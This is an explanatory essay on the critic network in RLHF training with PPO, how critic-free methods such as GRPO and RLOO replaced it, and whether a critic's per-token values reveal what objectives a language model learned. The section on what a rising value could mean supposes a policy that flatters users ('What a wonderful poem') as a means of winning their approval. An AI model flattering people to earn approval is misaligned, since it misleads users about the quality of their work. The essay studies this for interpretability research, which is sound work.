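# How much goal information a language-model RLHF critic carried

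## What the critic does in RLHF, and what counts as goal information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

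For several years, the usual algorithm for the last step of RLHF was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called the critic, alongside the language model. At every token of an answer, the critic predicts how much reward the model will go on to earn. Much language-model training has since dropped the critic, mostly for engineering reasons. The change also matters to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and why they behave as they do. A running prediction of reward seems as if it might show what a model has learned to aim for, but whether it could depends on exactly what the critic predicts.

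### The four networks and one training step

The language model being trained is called the policy, or actor. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state and the next token is the action.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The reward model gives a finished response a single score. The critic, which many papers call the value function or value model, is usually as large as the policy. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the manual for an open training library, describes it as a language model with the policy's architecture and a final layer that outputs one number per token. Developers start it from a copy of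 the policy or the reward model. Reinforcement learning updates only the policy and the critic.

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks whether it is good, and the policy replies "What a wonderful poem". Real responses are hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and the numbers below are invented, but the procedure is the same.

The policy samples the reply one token at a time and closes it with an end-of-sequence token. The reward model then scores the whole reply once, and that score is assigned to the closing token. According to Lambert, implementers score only replies that reach this token because a reply cut off in the middle looks unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which makes its score unpredictable. They give cut-off replies a fixed penalty instead.

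Each token also receives a small KL penalty for having become more likely than it was under the reference model. (KL, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) A coefficient β scales the penalty. With β = 0.1, a token that is 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of 0.1, because the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. If "wonderful" is such a token and the penalty for "poem" is 0.02, the reply's total reward is 1.0 − 0.12 = 0.88.

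Next the critic reads the reply and outputs a value at each prefix. The value of a prefix s is the return that the current policy can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ G | s ], where G is the sum of all rewards still to come.

In RLHF, G is the final score minus the KL penalties still to be incurred, also called the KL-shaped return. General reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lambert notes that virtually all RLHF implementations don't, because the score applies to the whole reply. V(s) is an average over the continuations the current policy would write, so it shifts whenever the policy changes, even if the text and the reward model stay the same.

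From the values comes the advantage of each token, which measures how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward on the token itself (usually just its KL penalty), V(sₜ) is the value before the token and V(sₜ₊₁) the value after it. For the example:

| Token | Reward on the token | Value before it | One-step advantage | Advantage from observed rewards only |
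|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0 | 0.40 | +0.05 | +0.48 |
| a | 0 | 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| wonderful | −0.10 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.38 |
| poem | −0.02 | 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| end of sequence | +1.00 | 0.85 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The last two columns estimate the same quantity in two ways. The one-step figure uses the critic's forecast for everything after the token. The final column instead uses the reward the reply went on to receive, minus the value before the token. For "wonderful", that is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two according to a parameter λ between 0 and 1. It gives the one-step figure at λ = 0 and the final column's figure at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, the setting in NVIDIA's example configuration, "wonderful" gets about +0.36.

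Each step ends with two updates, and NVIDIA's library updates the critic first. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its predictions and the returns, so if it predicted 0.40 at the prompt and the return was 0.88, the update raises the prediction. Another reply to the same prompt might get a return of zero and lower the prediction again, and over many replies the prediction should settle near the average return. The library then updates the policy, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the reply. The library can repeat both updates several times on one batch (four times in the example configuration) before the policy writes new replies.

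### What the critic is for

The critic's purpose is to reduce noise in the policy updates. A score of 0.88 may be below average on an easy prompt but the best the policy has ever achieved on a hard one. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the score the policy would normally get, measures how much better or worse than usual a reply is. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the average policy update unchanged and can make individual updates much less erratic. V(s) is a natural choice of baseline.

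At λ = 1, a badly fitted critic makes policy updates noisier but leaves them correct on average (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*). A training run can therefore produce a good policy and a poor critic, so the quality of the finished model is weak evidence about the quality of the critic's value estimates. At lower λ, the critic's errors also bias the policy's updates, which gives developers more reason to care about them.

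Generating text takes only the policy, and Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) state in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that developers discard the critic after training. Because the critic isn't needed at deployment, they can give it information that the policy never sees, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. So even where a critic existed, a user of the released model had no value readout to consult, and a researcher could get one only if the developer had kept the critic.

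### Training without a critic

Critic-free methods compute their baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. The two best known are REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced GRPO and then used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the poem prompt, and they score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0 (leaving KL penalties aside). RLOO subtracts the average score of the other three replies from each reply's score. For the top reply that average is 0.2, so its advantage is +0.8. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, 0.4, which gives +0.6. In its original form, GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, its advantages are RLOO's multiplied by a constant, which is three quarters here.

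Either way, the result is one number for the whole reply. "What", "a", "wonderful" and the closing token all receive the same +0.8, so the calculation doesn't attribute the good score to any particular part of the text. Lambert connects this with two ways of framing the problem. PPO with a critic treats each token as a separate decision, while GRPO and RLOO treat the whole reply as one decision with one reward.

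The group average in GRPO or RLOO still estimates V at the prompt, because, as Venkatraman and colleagues observe, the prompt's value equals the expected leave-one-out baseline. But these methods don't estimate V at later prefixes, so they don't record where in the reply the policy's expected reward rose or fell. Researchers can estimate the value at a later prefix by sampling many continuations from it and averaging their rewards. They also test critics against these Monte Carlo estimates, which take far more compute than the critic's single pass over the text.

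Lambert gives two practical reasons why developers made the switch. GRPO saves the memory that another copy of the model would take up, and it avoids learning a value function from a language model, which researchers had not settled on a good way to do.

### How common critic-free training now is

In *Recent reasoning research*, an Interconnects post written during the wave of work that followed DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, Lambert called GRPO the most popular algorithm of the moment and said the move away from critics was happening because "value functions are hard". Lambert also cautioned that GRPO did not represent the whole field, since many leading laboratories were not using it. Laboratories that didn't use GRPO had not necessarily kept a critic, however. Kimi k1.5, one of the projects discussed in the post, used a different algorithm that also had no value function, while Open-Reasoner-Zero,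 another, stayed with PPO and GAE.

Sources from 2026 also describe a move away from critics. A survey of post-training methods, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes PPO with a learned critic as the dominant approach up to then and says that recent work favours critic-free methods. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) goes further, saying that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since DeepSeek-R1, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. The documentation for Hugging Face's *TRL*, a widely used training library, marks the PPO trainer as "experimental" but not the GRPO and RLOO trainers.

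Critics are still in use. NVIDIA still describes PPO as widely used for alignment, and several papers in 2026 brought the critic back. The most substantial case is *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method trains a critic on one response per prompt and was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues wanted to avoid the delays that come from learning in groups. On a long coding task, some attempts take far longer than others, and GRPO must wait for the slowest attempt in a group before it can learn from any of them. A critic lets the system learn from each attempt as it arrives. Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for every policy update so that its forecasts keep up with the changing policy.

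Whether a critic is worth using seems to depend on the batch size and on how long and complex the task is. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that PPO generally did better when each update drew on few responses. GRPO caught up as batches grew, but it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. In their longest setting, where agents worked at a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts per update, the largest batch they tried. If tasks keep getting longer, critics may well become more common again.

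This picture comes mostly from open models and published research, so it gives little information about what the large closed developers do. Also, most of the critics that have come back are not RLHF critics in the older sense. Hou and colleagues, Venkatraman and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all train on tasks with a verifiable reward, one that a rule or program computes, such as whether the final answer is correct. Many such runs also switch the KL penalty off. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V(s) is then the probability that the policy will get the problem right from state s. We can learn much less about learned objectives from that probability than we might from a forecast of human approval.

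### What a rising value could mean

In the poem example, the critic's estimate of expected reward jumps from 0.50 to 0.80 on the word "wonderful", where the flattery in the reply begins. This jump alone doesn't show that the model has a goal to flatter the user, because it can be interpreted in three quite different ways, and only one concerns the model's goals.

If a critic's estimate rises when praise appears, the rise may reflect what training rewarded. If the people who supplied the preferences liked warm replies, the reward model will have learned to score praise highly, and a critic that predicts those scores well will raise its estimate when praise appears. Developers can check how the reward model treats praise without a critic, by using the reward model to score pairs of replies that differ only in how much they praise.

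Or it may reflect how likely this policy is to get a high score. Suppose the reward model gives no credit for praise and rewards only detailed, well-organised comments, but the policy usually writes such comments after a warm opening and tends to ramble after a cool one. The value will still jump on "wonderful", because the policy does better from there. With the same prefix and reward model, the jump would vanish for a policy without this tendency. Here the value carries information about the policy's competence rather than its goals. Sampling continuations from before and after the word, and examining their content as well as their scores, would reveal the tendency.

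The remaining possibility is that the policy itself pursues the user's approval. A policy with that goal would use praise as a means to approval and try something else if praise stopped working, for instance with a user who has just said that compliments annoy them, whereas a policy that had only learned to praise poems would keep praising them. On ordinary training prompts, the two policies might write exactly the same replies. They would then earn the same scores and have the same value at every prefix, since V(s) depends on the policy only through the continuations it produces. To tell them apart, one has to change the situation and see what they do.

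Only this last reading describes the policy's goal. "Goal information" here therefore means what we can learn from a signal about the outcomes a trained policy tends to pursue, beyond what we can already learn from the known reward. Developers who run RLHF already have the reward model, so they would learn nothing new about goals from a critic that only reproduced it, however accurately.

The readings are related, which leaves room for disagreement. If a policy reliably wins approval from many different prefixes, that is some evidence that it is aiming at approval. A critic that accurately estimated the policy's chances of approval from each prefix might have made this pattern easy to spot, or it might have added little to what the reward model and the policy's own replies already showed.

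One view is that dropping the critic did little harm to interpretability, because the critic held little information about the policy's goals that wasn't available elsewhere. The opposing view is that dropping it removed a uniquely easy way to see, token by token, what objectives a policy had learned.

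## The case that the critic was a cheap view of learned objectives

The first argument for the critic is that it took little extra work to read. Researchers who want to know whether a network represents some property, such as whether a reply is flattering, often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's internal activations. They have to choose the property in advance and collect labelled examples of it. A critic required neither step. Developers using PPO had already trained one, although doing so took substantial resources. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained critic could produce a value for every token of a text in a single forward pass.

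A critic's estimate should move with anything that changes the expected reward, including things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe for flattery can find only flattery. Suppose a developer sorts every token in a batch of replies by how much the value rose there, and reads the hundred largest jumps. If many of them fall on sentences like "I double-checked this answer," the developer has found something to investigate without having to guess it first. This is probably the most valuable use a critic could have had, because safety researchers worry most about objectives that nobody meant to train.

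The values also divide a reply's score among its tokens. In the poem example, the return was 0.48 higher than the critic's forecast at the prompt. The five one-step advantages (0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.03 and 0.15) add up to 0.48, and the largest is for "wonderful".

The sum is correct for any critic, however bad, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Whether the shares are correct depends on the individual values. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that PPO critics can distinguish good responses from bad ones, but their values often stay nearly flat at points within a response where the true expected reward changes sharply.

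Unlike a per-token reward model, the critic also tracks the current policy. A developer who saved a copy of the critic every few hundred steps could run all the copies on the same text and see which openings' predicted scores had risen during training. If the value after a compliment rose while the reward model stayed fixed, either the critic had become more accurate or the policy had become better at turning compliments into high scores. The developer could not detect that change in the policy from the reward model alone.

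### Herd's argument for reading values from a critic

The broadest argument for looking at critics comes from Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much AI alignment discussion. Herd, who has worked on computational models of learning in the brain, starts from animal experiments in which the dopamine system behaves much like a critic. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's dopamine system learns to respond to the light and stops responding to the pellet. If food follows only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. Herd hypothesizes that human preferences work the same way, even for abstractions. On this view, when people value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a learned forecast of reward. Herd acknowledges that there is no direct data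 on how the system handles abstract ideas.

If the hypothesis is right, an AI built like a brain would have its values in one fairly simple place. Its critic would take whatever the system was thinking about and output how strongly to pursue it. Developers could read that number much more easily than they could interpret the rest of the network, and they could change it. Herd imagines prompting a system to think about human flourishing, then strengthening the connections from the active concepts to the critic. Because the critic's estimates would guide the system's planning and, over time, train new habits, Herd expects this to work better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing at the internal structure behind it.

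Herd doesn't claim this would solve alignment. Developers would still have to work out what they want the system to value and which representations feed the critic, and the system's values might shift later. The argument also concerns a hypothetical agent with explicit goals. Herd says systems at the time lacked such goals, and was unsure whether ChatGPT used a critic.

Applying the argument to RLHF critics therefore extends it, and only the claim that a critic is an easy place to read values carries over. The part about editing does not. Editing a trained language model's critic would not change the model's output, because the model generates text without it. Even during training, an edit at λ = 1 would affect only the noise in the policy's updates.

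A commenter on the post doubted even that. The commenter argued that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but that they don't prefer heroin. They avoid it because of learned behaviour, which is stored in the actor, so examining the reward circuitry alone would give the wrong picture of their values. The commenter also suggested that some of a critic's signals lead the learner towards useful habits without marking anything the learner will end up valuing.

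Herd agreed that the actor controls much of what people do, but replied that the actor does what the critic has trained it to do, so the critic still determines behavior "minus generalization errors". Herd added that people avoid heroin partly because they picture the withdrawal and ruined life that would follow, and the critic gives that picture a very low value. On this account, the information is in both the actor and the critic, and the critic's version probably updates faster.

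For RLHF, the objection seems stronger than the reply. No critic scores the options while an ordinary language model writes, so Herd's point about thinking ahead has no direct counterpart. V(s) also has a gap much like the one the commenter describes, because it averages over what the policy would write after a prefix but leaves out how likely the policy was to write that prefix. A prefix full of outrageous flattery could have a very high value even if the policy would almost never produce it. To find out whether the policy steers towards high-value text, a developer would also have to look at the policy's token probabilities. These also take little compute to obtain, so the objection weakens the case for reading the critic alone more than the case for having one.

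### Using a critic to choose the words

In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the critic helps write text. They kept the critic, which most developers discarded, and combined it with the finished policy in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method that the AlphaGo programs used to play Go.

Before the model writes each token, the search explores possible continuations, up to 50 times in the largest setting. Each time, it uses the policy's probabilities and the values found so far to select a promising partial text. It lists the policy's most likely next tokens as branches to explore later, gets the critic's value for the partial text, and uses it to update the average value of each choice that led there. The method then favours the token whose branch the search visited most often.

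The largest gains came when GPT-2 Large had to continue a negative passage in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Ordinary sampling from the policy succeeded 52% of the time, and the search succeeded 87%. In a second task, the search cut toxicity by 34%, measured on the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt. The gain was much smaller in the chatbot task, which used a model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. This was the only one of the four tasks whose reward model came from human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The chatbot's average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and its win rate with human judges rose by five percentage points.

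Liu and colleagues also replaced the critic with the reward model, and tried using the critic without the search:

| How the text was chosen | Positive continuations | Chatbot's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy | 52.4% | 1.72 |
| Search guided by the critic | 86.7% | 1.75 |
| Search guided by the reward model | 81.0% | 1.70 |
| Critic's value for each next token, no search | 62.5% | 0.89 |
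| Best of 50 finished texts, by the critic | 51.5% | not reported |
| Best of 50 finished texts, by the reward model | 72.2% | not reported |

The critic was the better guide to partial text, and the reward model was much better at judging finished text. This fits their training and supports the claim that the critic offered something the reward model didn't, although the reward model came fairly close on the sentiment task.

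The result without search is less encouraging. When Liu and colleagues sampled from the policy's ten or so most likely next tokens according to the critic's values, the chatbot's reward fell by almost half. Some of the drop may have come from ignoring the policy's own preferences among those tokens, which made the text in the sentiment task noticeably less fluent. Still, reading a critic for interpretability means looking at the value of one token after another, which is closer to this method than to a search that averages many values.

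On the sentiment task, the critic helped find positive continuations in many cases where the policy alone would have failed. So the critic contained information about how to get reward that the policy's behaviour did not yet reflect. That makes it useful for steering, but harder to interpret as a description of the policy's objective.

The experiments also showed that a critic's values are not always in usable reward units. Some PPO implementations rescale the rewards in each batch, so the critic learns to predict the rescaled returns. Others adjust β during training, often without recording its final value. Liu and colleagues had used both practices for their chatbot, so they had to approximate part of the search. Comparing a critic's values with the original reward scores requires a record of these settings as well as the critic.

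Liu and colleagues recommended that developers consider saving their critics. The study's models were small even for 2023, and its result is best taken as evidence of what critics from that period could do.

### What critics have shown on reasoning tasks

The more recent readings come mostly from critics trained on verifiable rewards. Open-Reasoner-Zero rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty, so its critic estimated the policy's chance of answering correctly. In the project's first write-up, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) coloured each token of a bad response green where the critic's value was higher and orange where it was lower.

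The full *Open-Reasoner-Zero* paper (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern on a question about a deck dealt in a circle, which asks for the expected number of pairs of neighbouring cards with one red and one black. The model correctly works out the answer, 1352/51, but then tries to simplify the fraction, writes the same expression repeatedly, and breaks off mid-repetition. The critic's values are lower on the repetitive text than on the coherent working. This makes sense even though the right answer has already appeared, because a policy stuck in a loop is unlikely to submit it.

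The critic marked the place where the response went wrong, as its supporters would hope. But anyone reading the response could see the problem without the critic, and one selected example doesn't show how reliably the critic would catch other problems.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure the effect more broadly. For all the tokens after the first notable repetition in a response, they compared the average advantage PPO gave with the one GRPO would have given. PPO's was lower in most training iterations, which they interpret as the critic identifying and penalising repetition.

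This interpretation conflicts with how the advantages were calculated. Training used λ = 1, so before normalisation the advantage is the final reward minus the value. If a repetitive response earns 0, a value of 0.6 gives an advantage of −0.6, and a value of 0.1 gives only −0.1. A critic that recognised repetition and lowered its estimate would therefore make the penalty on those tokens smaller. Something else must explain why PPO's advantages were more negative, perhaps the different ways in which the two methods normalise them. The coloured text is better evidence that the critic responded to repetition.

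Hu and colleagues released the critic's weights along with the policy's, so other researchers can check how the critic behaves on more text. However, this critic predicts whether an answer will be correct, rather than whether people will approve of it.

Other researchers have found uses for a critic's output within training. *S3AC* (2026) combines value estimates with the policy's past success rates to choose which problems to train on next. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains two small critics and uses their disagreement to find uncertain or informative states. These uses suggest that values can carry information about difficulty and uncertainty, but neither involves working out what the policy is trying to achieve.

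### What researchers learned from a value function in a video game

The most detailed example of what a value function can reveal is in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which used PPO to train a small network to play CoinRun. In this game, a character dodges enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin was the only reward, so the value was the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for the time it would take.

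A value of 0.94 says that the agent will probably succeed but not why. To find out, Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides a network's output among the internal activations that produced it. If a hidden layer has activations a, and F(a) is the value that the rest of the network computes from them, then the share of activation i is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

The method scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual level and adds up each activation's contribution to the change in value as it does so. These contributions sum to F(a) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues then grouped activations with similar attribution patterns and found that many groups corresponded to objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. They could then show which objects on the screen were raising or lowering the value.

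This let them explain particular mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200, and in one failure it jumped into a buzzsaw that a passing enemy had briefly hidden from view. They also searched for moments with unusually high or low advantages, which can indicate errors in the value function. At one moment, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved shape in the background as if it were a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the crouching agent as if it were a buzzsaw.

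Hilton and colleagues then tested their explanations by editing the network. They removed the buzzsaw feature and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The edited agent must have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws, because the original agent failed on 32% of levels when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible.

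The method had limits even in this simple setting. Only one of the network's five convolutional layers had features that were easy to interpret, and the attributions sometimes had the wrong sign. For example, part of a buzzsaw appeared to raise the value. The results also depended on varied training data. When the agent had trained on 100,000 levels, two researchers judged between 70% and 96% of its features to be interpretable. When it had trained on only 100 levels, their figures ranged from 4% to 53%.

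Features found in an RLHF critic may not be ones the policy uses, because the critic is often a separate network, as it was in Open-Reasoner-Zero. In CoinRun, one network produced both the value and the policy, which separated only at the final layer, with one unit for the value and nine for the possible actions. The policy therefore also had access to the features that researchers found through the value, and removing one changed the agent's behaviour. Attribution could explain a separate critic's forecasts, but researchers would need other evidence to show that the policy used the same features. An actor and a critic can also learn to track different things.

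Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of an RLHF critic, perhaps because so few developers kept their critics or because researchers expected to learn more from the policy and the reward model. The strongest version of the argument for critics is therefore about what someone could have done with them, and there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

The closest recent work, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plots a critic's values across the tokens of a response, but that critic belongs to a separate small policy that steers a language model by adjusting its internal features. The values distinguished correct from incorrect responses on HarmBench, a test built around harmful requests. The pattern was reversed on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

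*reward-lens* (2026) provides interpretability tools for reward models, which developers often use as the starting point for a critic. In tests on two production reward models, a simple form of attribution failed to predict which components affected the score when researchers intervened on them. Anyone applying attribution to an RLHF critic would therefore need to check the results by editing the network, as Hilton and colleagues did.

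## The case that dropping the critic cost little

Even if critics were easy to read, one could argue that researchers lost little by dropping them, because a developer could have learned almost everything that even a perfect critic would reveal by studying the reward model and the policy instead.

### No new evidence, a narrow job and a number anyone can recompute

The critic was trained on the policy's text, the reward model's scores and the KL penalties. It was not trained on the annotators' comparisons, so anything it learned about human preferences came through the reward model.

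Information theory has a theorem to match, the data processing inequality. If someone computes Y from X alone, then for any quantity W

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let W be the annotators' preferences, X everything that goes into the critic's training and Y the trained critic. The critic can't contain more information about the preferences than its inputs did. The same reasoning covers the policy's goals, since the critic learned about the policy only from its samples, and a developer who has the policy can generate more of those at will.

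The critic's job of reducing noise was also a narrow one. Any network that predicted returns accurately would do, however it got there, and critics sometimes failed even at this. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measured their usefulness by explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V(s)) / Var(G)

A critic's explained variance (EV) is 1 if it predicts every return exactly, 0 if it does no better than a constant, and negative if it does worse. Pan and colleagues proved that when the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, a critic with a negative EV makes the advantages noisier than the batch's average return would. They then trained a language model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the critic's EV was negative for about the first 150 steps. Training was faster and smoother when, for the first 50 steps, they used the average return instead of the critic's output.

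Finally, anyone with the policy and the reward model can recompute what the critic predicted by sampling continuations and averaging their rewards. With enough samples, this Monte Carlo estimate comes as close to the true value as the developer likes, so where the critic's prediction differs from it, the prediction is wrong.

### A training method built on the same reasoning

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) goes further and treats the usual critic as redundant. Once developers have collected their preference data, reinforcement learning adds no new reward information. Huang and colleagues therefore claim that training a reward model and then deriving a value model from it is "informationally equivalent to directly pretraining a value model". They don't claim that rewards and values are the same.

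Huang and colleagues train a value model before reinforcement learning begins, on the data that would otherwise have trained the reward model. They mainly use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several models answer each prompt and every answer has a score. The value model learns to predict that score at every token. Training moves each prediction towards the prediction one token later, and moves the last one towards the score. Because the value of an unfinished answer depends on which policy will finish it, the value model also receives a sample of the policy's answers to unrelated questions. They then freeze the value model and use its outputs as the advantages in PPO's policy update.

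The method did well on two benchmarks that report how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's:

| Training method | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 | 34.4 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| PPO with a critic | 36.3 | 35.0 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| GRPO | 34.1 | 35.2 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Frozen value model | 39.2 | 42.6 | 24.7 | 27.4 |

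These runs started from models that already followed instructions well. When Huang and colleagues started from a base version of Llama 3 8B and did all the fine-tuning themselves, the method's lead over PPO on Arena-Hard shrank to 0.1 points. The savings in memory and time were more consistent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method used 27.5 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 41.4 GB for PPO, and each step took 13 seconds instead of 23.

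Huang and colleagues also compared the frozen value model with PPO's critic directly, by checking how often each gave the better of two answers a higher value. On UltraFeedback, the frozen model was right 68.1% of the time with Llama and 64.5% with Mistral, against 60.6% and 57.6% for the critic. On prompts from a different dataset, the critic's accuracy fell to 57.5% and 53.8%, where guessing would give 50%. So the critic had learned rather little about human preferences that carried over to other models' writing. However, it only had to predict how its own policy's replies would score, which this comparison doesn't measure.

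The formal result behind the phrase "informationally equivalent" is that the pretrained value model and the values derived from the reward model lead to similar policy updates if both are close to the true values. This result is modest, because the same is true of any two good estimates of one quantity.

A more serious gap is that the value of a half-finished answer depends on what the policy will write next. Huang and colleagues argue that in open-ended tasks an answer earns about the same reward whichever policy wrote it, which is reasonable for finished answers. But for the policy that rambles unless it opens warmly, the value jumps at the word "wonderful" because of the policy's own habits, which nobody could work out from preference data. Huang and colleagues' value model receives samples of the policy's behaviour, yet they call it "policy-agnostic" when they explain why it generalises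 better than a critic. If they are right, training can do without policy-specific values, which are the ones that might have carried information about the policy's goals.

Huang and colleagues' own example also suggests caution about reading such a model token by token. The question is whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. One answer begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The value model gives "is" −0.62 in the wrong answer, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a penalty for the mistake, and −0.26 in the correct one. The two answers are identical up to and including that word, so the mistake can't explain the difference. Perhaps the model had received different samples of the policy's behaviour.

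### Equivalent information can be much harder to reach

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and they determine whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under perfect play. But a person given the rules and a position can't tell the result just by looking, and working it out by brute force would mean following impossibly many continuations.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses chess to show where the data processing inequality misleads. AlphaZero learned from the rules and from games against itself, with no human examples. Classical information theory therefore implies that its network, with tens of millions of parameters, contains almost no information beyond the rules and a short training program. The paper attributes this odd conclusion to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For an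 observer with limited computing power, the result of thousands of hours of computation is useful. Chess engines depend on such stored results. The leading engines combine search with a network that estimates a position's value, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless until someone decrypts it. When the observer's computing power is limited, computation can create usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality.

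A critic also stores information about values that would otherwise take a lot of sampling to estimate. Suppose a reply is 1,000 tokens long and a developer wants to estimate the value at every prefix from 100 continuations each. If the continuations average 500 tokens, the policy must generate 50 million tokens, whereas the critic makes one pass over 1,000. The sampled estimates would still be rough. If half the continuations earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard error is 0.05, so a rise of 0.05 from one token to the next would be hard to distinguish from noise. Li and colleagues also note that this kind of sampling takes more computation as responses get longer.

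Chess exaggerates the difficulty, though. A critic's value is more like one particular player's chance of winning from a position than the result of perfect play, and we could estimate that chance by having the player finish the game a hundred times. Checking a single suspicious word takes continuations from two prefixes, or about 100,000 tokens under the same assumptions. That would be enough to confirm a jump as large as the one on "wonderful", from 0.50 to 0.80. The critic's real advantage was in scanning many replies when nobody knew where to look.

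The no-new-evidence argument would also imply that interpretability tools are useless. A policy's weights already determine everything the policy will do, so no method of studying them adds evidence in the theorem's sense. Researchers still build these tools because they can't understand the weights by looking at them.

A narrower but still substantial case remains that dropping the critic cost little. A developer who wants to know what annotators liked can learn this better from the comparisons and the reward model, since a critic carries that information only second-hand. Recomputing values also works well in place of a critic at a handful of prefixes, provided the developer still has the policy, the reward model, the reference model and β. It works poorly for scanning a large collection of text, and it is impossible for earlier stages of a training run if nobody saved the policy from those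 stages.

### Whether RLHF needed the critic

Training results also supported the view that critics were dispensable. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences about dialogue, using PPO with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Lower values of λ made the updates rely more on the critic's forecasts, and the policy earned less reward as that reliance grew. They argue that a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates aren't very noisy and the critic's errors outweigh the benefit of its noise reduction.

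They also compared complete methods, with GPT-4 judging the replies against reference answers. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Method | Role of the critic | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Forecasts and baseline | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Simple policy gradient, λ = 1 | Baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with average past reward | None | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
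| RLOO, four replies per prompt | None | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows are the most informative. REINFORCE here subtracts the average of all rewards so far, which is the same number for every prompt, and it did slightly better than using a learned model that predicts a baseline for each prefix. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that RLHF doesn't need to model partial replies.

The gap between PPO and the other methods is probably overstated. With Llama, PPO's dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the simple policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run. A critic also can't help much when replies are only a few dozen tokens long.

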